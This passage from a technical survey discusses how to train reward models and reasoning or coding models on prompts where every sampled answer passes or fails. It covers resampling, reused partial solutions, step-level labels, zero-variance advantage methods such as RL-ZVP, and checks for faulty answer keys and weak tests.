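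These experiments provide little evidence about the hardest prompts because Xiong and colleagues had already removed every problem that the untrained model failed 16 times out of 16. Even if they had kept those problems, one with a 1% pass rate would reach the cap of 32 samples without a pass 72% of the time.

For a reward model, the developer generates the extra samples only once, when building the dataset. The bigger worry is label quality, because sampling until a rare outcome appears also finds rare labelling errors. If 0.5% of the answers to a hard problem are sound and another 1% reach the right number through bad reasoning, two thirds of the answers that pass are flawed. On an easy problem, if the generator gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and the answer check wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, about ten of every eleven rejected answers are correct.

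Weak tests show the same effect. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) checked programs that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had written and that had passed their task's public tests. Of these programs, 20.7% were wrong on CodeContests and 64.5% were wrong on TACO, a harder benchmark. The public tests caught similar shares of the wrong programs on both (91.3% and 87.9%), so most of the difference comes from correct programs being rarer on TACO. A developer who samples adaptively should therefore recheck the rare outcomes, which takes little work because there are few of them.

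### Borrowing answers from another generator

A stronger generator may sometimes pass a prompt that the original generator always fails, and a weaker one may sometimes fail a prompt that the original always passes. Sampling from these other generators can take much less compute than drawing hundreds of samples from the original, but it gives the reward model a new shortcut, recognising which generator wrote the answer.

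Suppose half the answers to every prompt come from a strong model that is right 80% of the time, and half from a weak one that is right 20% of the time. A scorer that uses only writing style, marking the strong model's answers correct and the weak model's wrong, classifies 80% of the answers correctly and has an AUC of 0.80. Its AUC is the same within each prompt, so the within-prompt test that detects the difficulty shortcut does not detect this style shortcut. In best-of-N selection, the answers usually all come from one generator, so the same scorer picks at random.

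A reward model is most likely to judge answers by the generator's style on the prompts that the second generator was added to fix. If the weak model always fails and the strong one sometimes passes, every pass has the strong model's style. Reward models can learn to tell generators apart, since Dou and colleagues used that task for the whole first round of POLAR's training. A developer can reduce the risk by pairing the strong model's passes with its own failures wherever it has both, and by testing the reward model on answers from one generator at a time.

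Shum and colleagues tested whether to mix attempts from different generators when training a reward model for coding agents. They trained it on attempts by the generator under test, by Claude Sonnet 4, or by both, and measured the results separately on Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Training attempts from | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best-of-32, Flash (%) | Best-of-32, Max (%) |
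|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator under test | 0.785 | 0.727 | 0.148 | 0.067 | 58.6 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.728 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 58.2 | 70.6 |
| Both | 0.804 | 0.751 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 59.6 | 70.2 |

The mixture gave the best AUC for both generators. Recognising which generator wrote an attempt can't explain this, because each test used attempts from only one generator. The effect on selection is less clear, because best-of-32 accuracy rose by five tasks out of 500 for Flash and fell by four for Max. The results also pool all tasks, so they don't show how much the mixture helped on tasks that one generator always passed or always failed.

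### Changing the task

If a model never solves a task, training it on easier versions as well may help it learn. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search problem that their base model never solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, nor did rewards for partial progress, finer credit for individual steps or an incentive for varied answers. Adding easier instances to the training set was enough for the model to learn the hard ones. Very easy instances alone didn't help, but mixing in every easier instance they had worked well, so they didn't need to find the ideal difficulty.

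This is one artificial task with versions of graded difficulty, which most mathematics and coding datasets don't have. Easier versions would give a reward model both passes and failures to train on, but the mistakes may not resemble those made on the hard version.

Another way to make a problem easier is to start partway through a solution. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, did this with problems that a model almost never solved in 512 attempts. They sampled until they had one correct solution to each problem, which takes about 1/p samples if each attempt succeeds with probability p, and then had the model continue from several points along that solution. Accuracy stayed near zero until the given part included the key idea, then jumped. They trained the model on both the shortened problems and the originals, updating it only on text it had just written itself.

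The strongest alternative was to fine-tune the model on the correct solutions before reinforcement learning. Continuing from partial solutions reached the same training reward with half the compute, counting the initial sampling, and ended with more than three times the accuracy on the hard problems. Training on the shortened problems alone also improved results on the original problems. The method still worked when the partial solutions came from a different model family.

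Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, reuse partial attempts to make hard tasks easier and easy tasks harder. In their method, Prefix Sampling, the model makes eight attempts at a task. If one or two pass, it tries again from partway through a successful attempt. If six or seven pass, it tries again from partway through a failed one. A controller adjusts the length of the reused part to keep the new pass rate near one half.

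Prefix Sampling discards groups in which none or all eight outputs pass, and works only on groups that come close to either extreme. On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary run's best score in half the time and peaked at 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary run. A 32-billion-parameter model trained 1.55 times as fast. In a smaller mathematics experiment, training converged 1.92 times as fast with both head starts and handicaps, but only 1.13 times as fast with head starts alone. The handicaps helped even though Zhu and colleagues had already removed the easiest problems, presumably because others became easy during training.

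A failed attempt can also be a useful starting point if something measures its progress. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for how much of the necessary evidence they find. Groups in which no attempt earned the full reward made up 20% to 33% of each batch early in training. For these groups, the agent goes back to the best attempt's last useful search and continues from there. If the new attempt earns more, it replaces the worst one in the group.

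These studies all trained generators, but the idea would carry over easily to reward-model data. A reused opening plus a new ending is a complete answer to the original prompt, so an answer check can label it. Two answers with the same opening make a close pair, which the reward model can only tell apart by their endings. Pairing an answer built on a reused opening with an ordinary failed answer would be riskier, because the reward model could learn to recognise the opening.

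### Separating answers with the same outcome

When every answer to a prompt fails, the answers may fail at different points, and finer labels can record where. The best evidence for reward models is PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues trained their best process reward model on its step labels, even though most of its solutions reach a wrong answer. These labels need to come from a person or a judge, because Monte Carlo step labels can't distinguish good steps from bad ones on problems that the generator never solves.

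*SCOPE-RL* applies finer labels to the training of generators, with one method for hard problems and another for solved ones. Before training, a model breaks each problem into a chain of sub-questions with checkable answers. If fewer than half of eight attempts at the original problem pass, the generator tries again with the sub-questions in the prompt. Let m be the number of sub-questions and k the number it answers correctly before its first mistake. The reward is

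$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{k}{m}+\tfrac12\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{every sub-question and the final answer are right}].$$

With four sub-questions, an attempt that gets the first three right earns 0.375, while one that misses the first earns nothing, even if it guesses the other three correctly. A group in which every attempt fails therefore still yields an update if some attempts got further than others.

A second stage returns to the original problems and ranks correct solutions by quality. A language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, backtracking or wrong, and the reward favours short solutions with many useful steps. Wrong answers still earn zero, so this stage helps with groups that all pass but not groups that all fail.

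On one training set, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 55.8% over four benchmarks with ordinary GRPO, 65.9% after the first stage and 66.4% after both. On another, the averages were 53.6%, 62.4% and 64.8%. Most of the accuracy gain came from the sub-questions. The full method also produced solutions 16% to 27% shorter than GRPO's. But the sub-questions add new information, because someone or something has to supply their answers, and the second set of attempts requires extra sampling. The comparison matched the amount of optimisation but did not account for supplying the answers or the extra sampling.

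A reward model can distinguish between attempts that get the same test result. Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score to the test result in reinforcement learning, so that such attempts could earn different rewards. Their coding agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 51.8% with test results alone. This is risky when every attempt in a group fails, because a high score may mean only that the attempt looks like a success. If training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, even tiny score differences produce full-sized updates.

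### Rewarding and penalising uniform groups directly

Under ordinary GRPO, training does nothing useful on prompts whose sampled outputs all pass or all fail. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this with a set of such prompts, and the updates came almost entirely from the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

RL-ZVP, the method that Le and colleagues propose, changes the advantage for these groups and leaves mixed groups alone. It makes the answers more likely if they all pass and less likely if they all fail. The size of the change depends on each token's entropy H, which measures how uncertain the model was when it chose that token:

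$$A=\begin{cases}\alpha H & \text{if all pass}\\ -\alpha\,(H_{\max}-H) & \text{if all fail,}\end{cases}$$

where H_max is the highest entropy in the answer and α is usually 0.1. When every answer is right, the uncertain choices get the most credit. When every answer is wrong, they get the least blame, so that the model stays free to explore alternatives at those points.

The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was 8.61 points, for the 8-billion-parameter model on OlympiadBench. The average gain over six benchmarks was 5.2 points for that model and 2.8 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger model averaged 55.1%, compared with 49.6% for dynamic sampling, which used over five times as many samples.

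RL-ZVP's gain over GRPO depends on its entropy formula and on the value of α. On three benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 49.9% with RL-ZVP and 46.8% with GRPO. Replacing the entropy formula with a flat reward of 1 or −1 gave 46.9%, almost no gain. Halving α to 0.05 also gave almost no gain, and raising it to 0.3 gave 45.8%, worse than GRPO. The weak result for flat rewards fits the earlier finding that plain REINFORCE does better without all-fail groups.

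Later comparisons suggest that entropy isn't the best guide. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models only on zero-variance groups, using a different token-level estimate of correctness, and they scored 3.2% higher on average than models trained with RL-ZVP. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared RL-ZVP, in the same training pipeline, with ReLIFT, which fine-tunes the model on a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions. With two small Qwen3.5 models, ReLIFT did slightly better on image benchmarks and slightly worse on text and video, so access to a stronger model gave no clear advantage.

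Researchers also disagree about whether to penalise all-fail groups. Xu and colleagues learn only from failures, but they scale each group's penalty by the share of its answers that pass, so a group with no passes has no effect. They reason that making 16 wrong answers less likely doesn't determine which answers become more likely, and those could be wrong too. By contrast, *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives more weight to prompts with few or no passes, and reports that this particularly helps models trained from scratch. For groups that all pass, *EchoRL* looks for parts of the answers that are still worth learning from.

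None of this has an obvious use in training a conventional reward model. The closest equivalent is cross-entropy on single answers, which already rewards high scores on all-pass prompts and low scores on all-fail ones, and also teaches the model to recognise difficulty. A generative verifier trained by reinforcement learning is a better candidate, because its verdicts on one solution can also all receive the same reward. Heimdall and similar verifiers have so far been trained with such data filtered out.

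### Uniform outcomes as a warning about the labels

Before drawing more samples for an all-fail prompt, a developer should consider whether the test or the answer key is wrong. Shum and colleagues suspected such errors, so they removed every task with no successful attempt from SWE-RM's data. They also removed incomplete attempts and bad tool calls, and the cleaning as a whole reduced more than 400,000 attempts to about 100,000. Because this was data cleaning rather than an experiment, it doesn't show how many of the removed tasks were sound but hard.

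Problems with wrong reference answers are concentrated in the all-fail group. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 problems in the running example have a wrong reference answer and therefore always fail. They make up 5% of the dataset but 20% of the 250 all-fail problems. Checking those 250 finds all 50 errors with a quarter of the work of checking the full dataset. Deleting all 250 would also discard 200 sound problems.

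More samples help distinguish a wrong answer key from a hard problem. If a wrong key and a true pass rate of 5% seem equally likely at first, 16 failures make the wrong key about twice as likely as the hard problem, and 64 failures make it 27 times as likely. Comparing the failing answers is often more informative. If 14 of 16 failing answers are the same number, the key is worth checking, whereas 16 different numbers suggest that the problem is too hard for the generator. Agreement doesn't prove the key is wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

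An all-pass prompt may have the opposite fault, a test too weak to catch mistakes. Xu and colleagues found an extreme case in which a 4-billion-parameter model, checking its own answers to OlympiadBench problems, rejected only 12.5% of the wrong ones. If its errors were independent, it would pass all of 16 wrong answers 12% of the time, and the problem would look too easy to keep. For code, a developer can check the tests by putting a bug into one of the passing programs. If the buggy version also passes, the task needs better tests before anyone can judge whether it is easy.
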